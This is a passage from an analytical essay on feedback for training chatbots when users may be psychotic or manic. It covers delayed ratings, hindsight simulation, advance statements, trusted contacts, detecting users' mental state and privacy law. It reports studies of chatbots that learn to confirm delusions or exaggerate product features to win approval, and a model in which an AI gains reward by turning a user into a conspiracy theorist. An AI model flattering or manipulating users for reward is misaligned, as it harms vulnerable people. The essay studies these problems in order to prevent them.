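Replacing users' ratings with a judge's scores removes the second of Tahseen's conditions, because the chatbot no longer earns a reward for agreeing. It doesn't remove the third, because an AI judge reads the same conversation as the chatbot and has no other source of information about the user's life. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists said similarly of rating answers that the risk depends on how isolated users are and whom they might consult. If a patient told a psychiatrist that the same van kept parking outside her house,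 the psychiatrist could ask her sister whether it belonged to a neighbour.

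## Asking the user at another time, or someone who knows them

A psychiatrist who doubts a patient's account can ask a relative, or wait a few weeks and ask the patient again. A chatbot developer could do both. Clinicians' guides and AI judges replace the user's judgment with someone else's, whereas a rating given after an episode, or instructions written before it, would still come from the user. A relative can't speak for the user in the same way, but may know what the user is like when well.

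### Rating an answer weeks later

Suppose the woman who believed her neighbours and employer were watching her gets treatment and recovers. Three months after she pressed thumbs-up, the developer shows her the answer about the van and asks whether the chatbot should have written it. If she says no, the new rating can replace the old one in the training data, and the preference model will learn to give lower scores to answers that confirm the user's beliefs in conversations like hers. This works even if the developer has retired the version of the chatbot that wrote the answer, because the preference model learns from the text.

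If the developer asks only how the past few months have gone, it is much harder to tell which answers helped. The people in the delusional chat logs exchanged about 61 messages a day with their chatbots, so at that rate a single score for eight weeks would cover more than 1,700 answers. Medication or a stay in hospital may also have mattered more than any of them. Asking about particular answers avoids this problem, but someone has to choose them. A random sample would mostly contain answers about things like recipes and logos, and selecting more relevant ones requires software that recognises signs of illness.

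The developer also doesn't know when an episode has ended. It could ask all users about old conversations after a fixed interval, so that nobody is singled out as ill. Many of the first-episode patients in the Athens study regained insight within a month, so one to three months might be long enough for many people in treatment. People who never see a doctor may need longer.

Many users who are asked later would never reply. Some would be in hospital or still too ill, and others would be ashamed of what they had written. People who recover may also stop using the chatbot, so a question inside the app might mostly reach those who have not recovered. Suppose a chatbot confirmed the delusions of 100 people, and three months later 60 have recovered and reject what it told them, while 40 still approve. If 10% of the recovered group and half of the others reply, the developer receives 6 rejections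 and 20 approvals, so approval appears to be 77% when it is really 40%.

Asking users later would help only if they had changed their minds by then. But in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who had acted on a false belief still held it.

Recovered users could find it easier to reply if the question is worded as being about someone else. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia whom a hospital had admitted against their will. They asked the patients, among other things, how they would react to a person in the condition that their own charts described. A developer could similarly show a recovered user a disguised extract from their earlier conversation and ask how a chatbot should answer someone who writes this. The developer would have to keep the conversation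 linked to the user's account for months. Anthropic currently removes that link from feedback to protect privacy.

### What patients think of involuntary admission afterwards

No one has published delayed ratings of chatbot answers by people who have recovered from psychosis or mania. The closest evidence comes from researchers asking psychiatric patients, weeks or months later, whether they had needed to be in hospital. One defence of involuntary treatment, the "thank you" theory, is that patients who refuse care will later be grateful that doctors overruled them.

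Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested this at two American hospitals. They interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission and reinterviewed 62% of them after discharge. Of the 64 patients who had at first denied needing hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Only 9 (5%) of the 198 who had at first accepted the need later denied it. The patients who changed their minds therefore mostly did so in the direction a developer would hope for.

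But the patients with the least insight were the least likely to change their minds. Among those who denied needing hospital but accepted that they had a mental illness, 25 of 39 (64%) changed their minds, compared with only 8 of 23 (35%) among those who denied both. With so few patients, the true figure for the second group could plausibly be from about 19% to 55%. Even so, delayed ratings seem likely to work worst for users with the least insight, whose immediate ratings are also the least reliable.

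Coercion mattered too. Among involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it at the second interview. The patients who changed their minds described the admission as just as coercive as before, and their feelings about it had not improved. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports a similar pattern in South Africa, where two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted.

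The wording of a delayed rating matters because a recovered user might think the chatbot was right to question his plan and still remember the conversation as humiliating. If the developer asks whether he liked the answer, he may say no. The developer would learn more by asking him whether the chatbot should answer the same way if he became ill again.

Larger European studies found somewhat more approval. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that, of 1,353 involuntary patients in ten countries, 62.6% approved of their admission when asked after three months, and the rest disapproved. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%, against 64.6% of the rest) and among those with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. Approval does not always rise with time. In England, only 40% of the involuntary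 patients whom researchers interviewed again after a year thought that their admission had been justified.

A patient who still disapproves is not necessarily still ill. Gardner and colleagues point out that doctors make mistakes, so some patients who denied needing hospital care may have been right. Approval can also mislead, if patients learn to describe their past in their doctors' terms. People might forgive an unwelcome chatbot reply more readily than being held on a locked ward, which is a far greater imposition. The hospital figures show that a large minority of patients may never endorse what others did for their good, but they are not a basis for predicting how many chatbot users would do the same.

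### Simulating the consequences

A developer could avoid the wait by simulating what happens next and then asking for the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present such a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice can distort this prediction. Training a chatbot on immediate ratings can therefore reward it for creating false optimism.

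In their main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers, played by another language model, who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features. Under ordinary training, the shopper compared pairs of conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. Under hindsight training, the shopper was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. In one example where no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

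The team then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their needs, and participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret. True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

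| Training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who compared only those would have missed the difference. The benefit also extended slightly beyond shopping. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

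The method works even if the simulated future is somewhat inaccurate, provided that the chatbot's answer can't change the facts used in the simulation. For example, the simulator can predict what happens after a shopper buys a certain television without using the chatbot's sales pitch. Exaggerating then doesn't help the chatbot, because it won't improve the simulated outcome.

Hindsight corrects a person's prediction of the outcome, but not their judgement of it. A shopper who learns that the television lacks 8K resolution knows that the advice was bad. A manic man shown a simulated future in which his savings are gone might reply that his invention will do better than the simulation predicts, or that great inventors always lose money at first. The woman who fears surveillance may not discover that she was wrong either, since she could explain a simulated month in which nobody approaches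 her by supposing that the spies are very careful. Liang and colleagues' mathematics assumes that a person's underlying preferences stay the same, but mania may change them.

The developer could ask a language model to play the man after his recovery and rate the answer on his behalf. The rating might then take account of lost savings and broken relationships as well as tone. But the model would be another AI judge, guessing what he would think after recovering, and nobody has compared such guesses with what recovered patients say. Liang and colleagues tested advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

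### Instructions written while well

Someone who has had several episodes of mania often knows how the next one will begin, and could tell the chatbot in advance what to do when it does. Psychiatry has a strong form of this, the self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which a patient, while well, consents to involuntary treatment in a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient signs it with a member of the treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which it was written. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, but German law does not.

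Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. They asked whether it was a good idea for a care plan written in advance to stay in force when the person falls ill and rejects it. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought it was, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

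The researchers also analysed 565 written explanations. Among people in favour, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking, and far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. Some felt the directive gave them control. One person who had already given staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me." People in favour were also more likely to have been detained at least once (36%, compared with 25% of those against).

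Half of the opponents raised practical problems, such as a plan going out of date, and 40% thought that their wishes during an episode were valid. One person wrote of mania, "I enjoy it, am happy, productive", and considered depression far more destructive. Another had a very controlling family and so feared being bound to a plan forever.

The 77% may overstate support. The question opened with the statement that some people consider the idea a good one. Only 5.6% of those on the mailing list completed the survey, and that figure includes carers. Most respondents were white British women, and many had a university education. They were also thinking of care plans and clinicians, and people who trust a psychiatrist to overrule them might not trust a technology company to do it.

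A chatbot version could be much milder, because it would change the chatbot's answers without forcing treatment on anyone. As a setting, it would need at least four parts:

- a trigger, such as mentioning two nights with less than four hours' sleep;
- instructions, for example to stop helping with large purchases and suggest calling a named friend;
- a rule for changing or cancelling the statement;
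- a date on which the user reviews it.

The developer could store the text and add it to the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Automated detection of the trigger is likely to produce mistakes. A new father might sleep three hours a night without being manic, so the chatbot should probably ask before it changes its behaviour.

The setting would differ most from a legal directive in how it is cancelled. If one tap turned it off, a manic user would probably do so as soon as it annoyed him. A delay of several days before a change took effect would give him time to reconsider, but he could open another account or use another company's chatbot in the meantime. The setting would therefore protect mainly against impulses that pass quickly. A longer delay would also hold people to statements that were wrong or out of date, and would raise the question of whether they have the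 capacity to cancel the setting.

The developer could also base the reward on such a statement, with an AI judge scoring each answer by how well it followed the user's own instructions. This would avoid some of the disagreement among clinicians about how to respond to a delusion. A man who knows that blunt contradiction makes him angry could ask the chatbot to change the subject, while someone else might ask it to be blunt. The developer could train on invented statements and conversations, so that the model learned to follow such statements in general without anyone's medical history entering the training data. The reward would have to penalise the model for restricting a user who was well, or the model would learn to apply every statement too early.

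A simpler option would change only the training data, not the chatbot's answers. A user could ask the developer to exclude ratings he gives during an episode. He would lose nothing by doing this, and if there were a false alarm, the developer would lose only a few ratings.

All these options depend on users knowing that they may become ill. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were in a first episode, so they would probably have had no reason to write a statement beforehand.

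### A relative or friend

In May 2026, OpenAI began to introduce an optional feature that lets adult users involve someone they know (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user nominates one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case and decides whether to send a notification. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

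The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and gets advice on how to check in, but does not receive a transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time. The feature does not cover psychosis or mania alone, so a manic user emptying his savings account would not trigger it unless he also talked about harming himself.

Few people may know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other users, and none had received an alert about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the reply suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available by voice and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers. It also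 said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user who is typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

By then it may be too late to choose well. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who already knew they were at risk, had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. But signing up takes the same foresight as writing an advance statement, and a person in a first episode of psychosis may have neither the warning nor the insight to do it. Someone who comes to believe her sister is plotting against her can also remove the sister from the settings just when the sister's view would be most useful.

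Trusted Contact sends information to the contact but collects none, so it is not a training signal. To use it as one, a developer would have to ask the contact questions, such as whether the user is sleeping or whether the van belongs to a neighbour. The answers would supply the outside check that an AI judge lacks. If the sister replied that the user had hardly slept for a week and was accusing people she normally trusted, the developer could give less weight to the user's ratings from that week. The sister would not need to read any conversations, but being asked would tell her that something in them had caused concern.

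Rewarding answers that the contact likes would be riskier, because contacts have interests of their own. A controlling husband could describe his wife's plan to leave him as a symptom, and would approve of a chatbot that told her to trust him. A woman who says that her partner tracks her phone may be right, and the partner may be the contact. Well-meaning contacts can also be mistaken. Parents might see mania in a son's sudden religious conversion, or miss a real episode because he hides it from them.

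A developer could reduce these risks by asking about specific facts, such as sleep, and by letting the user choose the contact while she is well. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that a chatbot can't replicate how a trained professional helps a patient decide whom to name. A user who distrusts her family could name a friend or a nurse, but isolation is common in psychosis, and some people have nobody suitable.

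### Whose preferences count when they change

The same man's advance statement, thumbs-up and delayed rating can conflict. He may want a cautious chatbot in March, an enthusiastic one in April when he is manic, and a cautious one again in June. Developers who take his preferences seriously still have to decide which of them to follow.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of training scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in their model the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change that state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving scores best under the reward functions of every state the person could reach.

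In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. In his original state, he rates this at −100. Once he believes the conspiracies, he rates more such material at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so converting him gives it a higher total from the third step onwards. Someone whose delusion grows as a chatbot confirms it could produce a similar series of ratings.

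Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Five of them correspond roughly to the signals a chatbot developer might use:

| Whose evaluation counts | Similar signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Thumbs-up, daily return | Changing the person can pay off |
| The person at the end | Delayed rating | Ignores objections made along the way |
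| The person at the start | Advance statement | Can lock in old preferences |
| One chosen version of the person | The user when well | Someone has to choose |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | None yet | May permit only inaction |

The weakness of the final evaluation is especially serious in psychosis. If a chatbot confirms a delusion halfheartedly, the user may recognize this within three months and rate the answer down, but if it confirms the delusion so convincingly that he never sees a doctor, he may still approve of the answer when he is asked to rate it. Delayed ratings are safest when something other than the chatbot, such as treatment, restores the user's judgement before he gives them.

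An evaluation fixed at the start has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and goes on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have strengthened the views he reports. An advance statement written in the early, unnoticed weeks of a manic episode could also preserve unhealthy preferences, so there is reason to write it with a clinician or confirm it some months later.

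Another of the eight objectives relies on the preferences a person would have had without the AI. This standard would rule out Bob's conversion, but mania often begins without a chatbot's involvement. The man might have been just as enthusiastic in April without the AI, and in that case the standard would count his enthusiasm as legitimate.

The mathematics can't show which preferences are symptoms. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe either manipulation or a change that most people would welcome, depending on how they are interpreted. A man who gives up a safe job to become a painter has also changed what he values, and his old self might have been horrified. Judging whether such a change is an illness or a decision takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as his sleep, his history and whether he can still weigh the risks.

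Gergel and colleagues' survey suggests that a partial answer is to let people choose, while they are well, which of their states should have authority. Most respondents with bipolar disorder would choose the well one. The person who valued mania would not, and a chatbot that followed that choice would treat them differently. This approach gives priority to the well self without assuming that it agrees with a psychiatrist, but it doesn't help people who have never had a chance to choose.

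For people whose preferences differ between illness and recovery, a developer could look for answers that they would prefer to no answer in both states. Carroll and colleagues warn that sometimes no such answer exists. But a manic man who wants to put his savings into an invention might accept help with writing down the idea and listing what he would need to test before spending anything. He could be glad of that help while manic, and he would still have his savings when he recovered.

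## Inferring a user's state from messages and behaviour, and its cost in privacy

A statement written in advance is useful only if something detects that the user is becoming ill, and a delayed rating is useful only if someone can pick out the answers worth asking about. Both need software that infers a person's mental state, which a developer could also use to remove unreliable ratings from training data. The software could analyse what people write, how long and at what hours they chat, and how they type. With access to a phone or wearable, it could also track their sleep and movement.

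### What messages reveal

Language models are fairly good at recognising delusions in the speech of people already known to have persecutory beliefs. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, used diaries that such people had recorded on their phones. Two clinical psychologists labelled 136 transcripts, one per person, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. Three language models then labelled the 122 that the team had not used to develop the models' instructions. The models' majority vote on whether a transcript contained a delusion scored 0.872 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of delusions found with the share of flags that are correct.

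When the models had only a list of delusion types, 40–48% of their labels were wrong, compared with 25–33% when they had definitions, exclusion rules and examples. The right answer was often debatable, since the psychologists had agreed on whether there was a delusion in only 61.8% of transcripts. Because every speaker had persecutory beliefs, the study can't show how often the models would flag a novelist or a woman with a real stalker.

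Results from chatbot conversations are weaker. Mehta and colleagues used a language model to find delusional messages in 19 people's chat logs. Most of the three human raters judged that a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional, though the raters agreed with one another only moderately (kappa = 0.53). In a companion study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, two researchers read every message that a model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The team also had trouble getting the model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. The team was trying to describe these logs, not to detect delusional conversations in general.

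Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, report better figures for a small classifier trained on Reddit posts. Half of the 3,000 posts came from forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling detached from reality, and half from forums about subjects such as cooking and physics. On posts kept back for testing, the classifier flagged 88% of those from the first group, and 94% of the posts it flagged came from that group. The posts were labelled only by forum, and when two people read 100 of them, their judgement matched the label 80% of the time. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the subject of a post, in which case it would also flag a worried sister asking about paranoia.

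All these systems label content, but the reliability of a rating depends on the user's insight. A man who writes that his illness is again telling him the neighbours are spies uses much the same words as a man who believes they are, but his thumbs-up is far more trustworthy. None of the studies tested whether software can tell the two men apart. Bergson and colleagues, who had only medical notes, call for studies that follow patients and include their chat logs. Such studies could compare a detector's flags with a clinician's assessment of the same person in the same week.

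Conversation length is a poor sign of illness by itself. Programmers also talk to chatbots for hours, and many of the conversations in the logs from delusional users were short. Time of day has a similar problem, because new parents and night-shift workers are also awake at four in the morning. A change from someone's usual hours would be more informative, but the developer would have to keep a record of those hours to notice it.

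### Sleep, typing and phone sensors

Sleep is the most promising signal for mania. In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026) followed 178 Canadian outpatients for an average of 540 days. The patients wore a ring that records sleep and movement, and filled in the Altman mania scale every week. Forty-three patients had at least one symptomatic period, meaning a score of 10 or more, and the team trained models to distinguish those periods from periods of normal mood. The best model using the ring's data detected 92% of the symptomatic periods and correctly identified 88% of the normal ones. Sleep data alone worked almost exactly as well.

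Halabi and colleagues wanted a method that would work for patients who don't report their symptoms, but they used patients' own reports to decide who was symptomatic. If a manic patient reported nothing unusual, the study counted that week as normal. The study therefore shows that a ring can match patients' own reports, but not that it can detect mania in someone without insight. The model also recognised only current symptoms and did not forecast future ones. The team left out periods of depression, which made the task easier than in ordinary use.

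*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies and found that mania tends to go with shorter sleep, more activity and more calls and messages. In one study, a model analysed the voices of 28 outpatients on phone calls. Given a manic recording and a non-manic one, it would have ranked the manic one higher for mania 89% of the time. But most of the 57 studies had 50 participants or fewer, and researchers rarely tested a model on a new group of patients. Remote monitoring has also not yet significantly improved patients' outcomes.

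Evidence on how typing changes with mania is inconsistent. Kutcher and colleagues describe one study in which people who used the backspace key most had higher mania scores, and another in which mania went with less backspacing. *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata* used a keyboard that records "how you type, not what you type". It found more irregular typing in 18 people with bipolar disorder than in 12 healthy people, but it examined planning and other mental skills, not mania.

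Relapse in schizophrenia has been harder to predict than early results suggested. Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, used phone data to learn each person's normal pattern of movement, calls, screen use and sleep, then flagged departures from it. They reported that the method detected 89% of relapses and correctly cleared 75% of negative cases (its specificity). According to *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, the study had 63 participants with schizophrenia and 27 without, and lasted three to six months.

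*Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (Cohen, Naslund and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same research group, tested a similar method in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. It followed 76 people with schizophrenia, 20 of whom relapsed, and 56 healthy people. Of the 188 anomalies the software flagged, only 13 (6.9%) correctly indicated a relapse. Anomalies were about twice as common in the month before a relapse as at other times, but a single anomaly was weak evidence of one. Pandemic restrictions had changed everyone's movements, and the phones delivered only 57% of the expected sensor data. Among the eight studies of phones and wearables in *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* (Smyrnis, Theleritis and colleagues, 2024), the best result was 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

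### Why most flags would be wrong

Most of these studies examined people with a known illness. Chatbot users are mostly healthy, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones. If 0.07% of users are in psychosis or mania, a million users include 700 cases. A detector with 90% sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, would flag 630 of them. The number of false flags depends on its specificity:

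| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

In a population of one million, the detector flags about 10,600 people at 99% specificity, and 94% of them are not ill. At the ring's specificity of 88%, it would wrongly flag about 120,000.

OpenAI describes this problem as a trade-off between precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall (sensitivity). By the same arithmetic, if the 0.07% is a raw rate of flags, a detector with a specificity of 99.93% would produce it even if no user were ill.

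*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge that flags suicidal and self-harm content, not psychosis, in real users' conversations with Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash. Clinicians who didn't know the judge's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such content in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2% but only 55% of its flags were correct. If it looked for something present in 0.07% of conversations, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 8% of its flags would be correct. Because there were only six true cases, its sensitivity is uncertain and could be as low as 54%. Slingshot employees led the study.

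Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a detector with 99.9% specificity checked every user weekly and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of healthy users at least once in a year. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as a writer working on a thriller about surveillance.

A second test can remove many of these errors. If a second detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checked everyone flagged by the first, and the two made unrelated mistakes, 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two programs that read the same messages will make many of the same mistakes, and both may flag the thriller. Sleep data would be a more independent check, but the developer would have to collect more private information about users.

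### How much error each use can bear

Suppose a share *p* of flags are correct, acting on a correct flag brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a false one does harm *H*. Acting on flags is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. When 6% of flags are correct, the benefit to an ill person must be more than about 16 times the harm to a healthy one. When 39% are correct, it must be more than about 1.6 times the harm.

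Discarding a rating easily passes this test. If flagged and unflagged people rate equally often, a developer using the 99% detector would lose about 1% of its ratings and remove 90% of those from ill users. A healthy user would notice no loss if her thumbs-up were discarded.

Wrongly flagging users can also remove useful ratings from the training data, because the people wrongly flagged are relatives, recovered patients and others who discuss delusions without having one. Their ratings could train a preference model to score honest answers higher in such conversations. A developer that discarded these ratings along with those of users who are unwell would need a substitute, such as clinicians' ratings of invented conversations.

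A developer could also use the inference to change the chatbot's answers. Shimgekar and colleagues gave chatbots a running score of how delusional the user's language was, and this substantially slowed the rise in such language over 34 turns. But the users were simulations based on Reddit posts, and the team measured success with the same score it gave the chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about patients. A mistake here would do moderate harm, such as making the chatbot too cautious when it helps the thriller writer and prompting it to ask repeatedly whether he has slept.

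Alerting someone else is far riskier. At 99% specificity, a developer that notified a relative about every flag would send nearly 16 false alarms for each true one. Human reviewers could remove many of them, as they do for OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature. But with 800 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week. At ten minutes per case, checking them would require about 35,000 full-time reviewers, who would mostly be reading the private conversations of healthy people. A mistaken visit from the police could do lasting harm, and even a justified one could confirm the fears of someone who believes the police are watching him.

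### What the inference costs the user

If a woman worried about a van outside her house asks a chatbot about it, and software labels her as possibly psychotic, the company holds health information she never gave it. She may not know the label exists, in which case she can't correct it. If she does find out and objects, the company can't tell from her objection alone whether the label is wrong, because someone without insight would reject even an accurate one.

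Storing the label creates further risks. A hacker could publish it, or a lawyer could demand it in a custody dispute, where "possible mania, March" might count against a parent even if the flag came from a 6% detector. Storing the conversation carries similar risks, but a short, searchable label is easier to find and to mistake for a diagnosis than a long, ambiguous transcript.

If the chatbot could read a stored flag about the user's state during training, and user approval still affected the reward, it might learn to agree more with the people the flag was supposed to protect. The flag would be a cue like the notes about gullible users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

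People who learn that a chatbot watches for signs of illness may also say less. A man might stop mentioning his voices, and so lose a chance to be advised to see a doctor. Detection then becomes less accurate because the remaining signs are more indirect. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not respond. Monitoring could also make a delusion partly true if the user already believes that machines are monitoring his thoughts.

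### How the law treats inferred health data

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article covers data that reveal sensitive information only by inference, and in 2023, in a case about Meta, that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. A flag that wrongly marks a healthy user as psychotic or manic would therefore probably count as health data too.

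The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which users must be able to withdraw as easily as they gave it. An advance statement that relied on inferring the user's health and took several days to cancel would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life or other vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most people in a manic episode are still legally able to. Users can also ask for a copy of their data, so a person in psychosis might read that a company had labelled them psychotic.

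The United States has no general equivalent. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not consumer chatbots. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, is much more relevant because it defines consumer health data to include what an algorithm infers from other information, and defines collecting to include inferring. A company needs consent to collect these data unless they are necessary for a product or service that the consumer has requested. It needs separate consent to share them, and consumers can sue over violations. A developer could argue that a chatbot needs to recognise mania to answer safely, but this argument would be harder to make for an inference used only to improve a future model.

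The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over allegations that the company had shared health information with advertisers, including Facebook, after promising to keep it private. In a 2022 settlement over children's data, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete both the data and the algorithms it had built with them. The FTC could similarly require a developer to delete a model trained on improperly obtained health inferences.

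State chatbot laws, by contrast, require some detection. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol with crisis referrals. From July 2027, operators there must report how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Neither law requires operators to alert relatives or the police, or to have a protocol for psychosis or mania.

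Other states restrict what companies and clinicians may do with such information. Utah bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, with some exceptions. Illinois bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. That ban doesn't appear to cover general-purpose chatbots that don't offer therapy.

### Designs that reveal less

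A developer can check whether an update has made its chatbot confirm more delusions without identifying the users who hold them. Sharma and colleagues used a system in which a language model summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without verbatim quotes. The researchers could learn that Claude had validated stories of persecution without seeing who had told them. Such analysis can't remove an unreliable rating or help a particular person. For privacy reasons, the system also analysed each conversation separately, so it would miss a belief that grew over several weeks of chats.

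Outsiders have to trust the company's account of such results. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). Sharing data with independent researchers would help, and it doesn't require sharing conversations. Mehta and colleagues plan to release a yes-or-no label for each message in their logs but none of the text, which would let others check their statistics but not whether the labels are correct.

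Detection on the user's device would keep the inference away from the company. The phone could check the conversation when the user presses thumbs-up and withhold the rating if it found signs of illness. Most people never rate anything, so the company couldn't tell a withheld rating from one that nobody gave. But a model small enough to run on a phone may not be accurate enough. The largest model that Chen and colleagues used has 357 billion parameters and would need about 180 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, so they ran it on private servers. Shimgekar and colleagues' classifier would fit on a phone, but it may flag anyone who discusses paranoia. The company would still receive the conversation if the chatbot ran on its servers.

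Keeping chat logs only briefly limits what a hacker or a lawyer can obtain, but a company doesn't fully control how long it keeps them. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until September. Deleting conversations quickly would also rule out asking a recovered user about them three months later.

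Asking for consent makes detection more acceptable. It also makes it more accurate, because people who know they are at risk are more likely to opt in. If 5% of those who opted in were manic in a given week, 83% of the flags from the 99% detector would be correct, compared with 6% among all users. People who opt in could also agree to share sleep data, which would reduce errors further. Kutcher and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, so a wearable might send only the total hours slept each night instead of a record of every movement. But people in a first episode would rarely have opted in.

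A developer who is cleaning up training data can discard the flag along with the rating. Software would check each rated conversation as it arrived, delete the rating if it found signs of illness, and count the deletion in a daily total. Nothing would link the result to an account, and the chatbot could never read it. This reduces the harm from an inference, but even such a brief check would probably count as processing health data under the GDPR, so the developer would still need a legal basis. Because no record of individual mistakes would remain, the developer would have to measure the software's error rate on invented conversations or on those of volunteers, including people whose religious beliefs or dialect the software might mistake for illness.

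The developer could avoid judging the person by excluding all ratings of conversations about certain subjects, such as surveillance plots, special missions and the chatbot's own consciousness. This would discard ratings from novelists and worried relatives as well as from people who are ill, and the developer would need clinicians' judgements to replace them. It would also fail to exclude a manic man's approval of a business plan, because the subject would not distinguish his rating from any other entrepreneur's.

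## When overriding a user's own verdict is justified

A developer that throws away a man's thumbs-up has overruled him, and so has one that locks his account or alerts his sister. Debates about whether companies may override users often treat such acts as one, though they interfere with a person to very different degrees. Four of them matter most here, listed from the least interference to the most:

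| What the developer does | What changes for the user |
|---|---|
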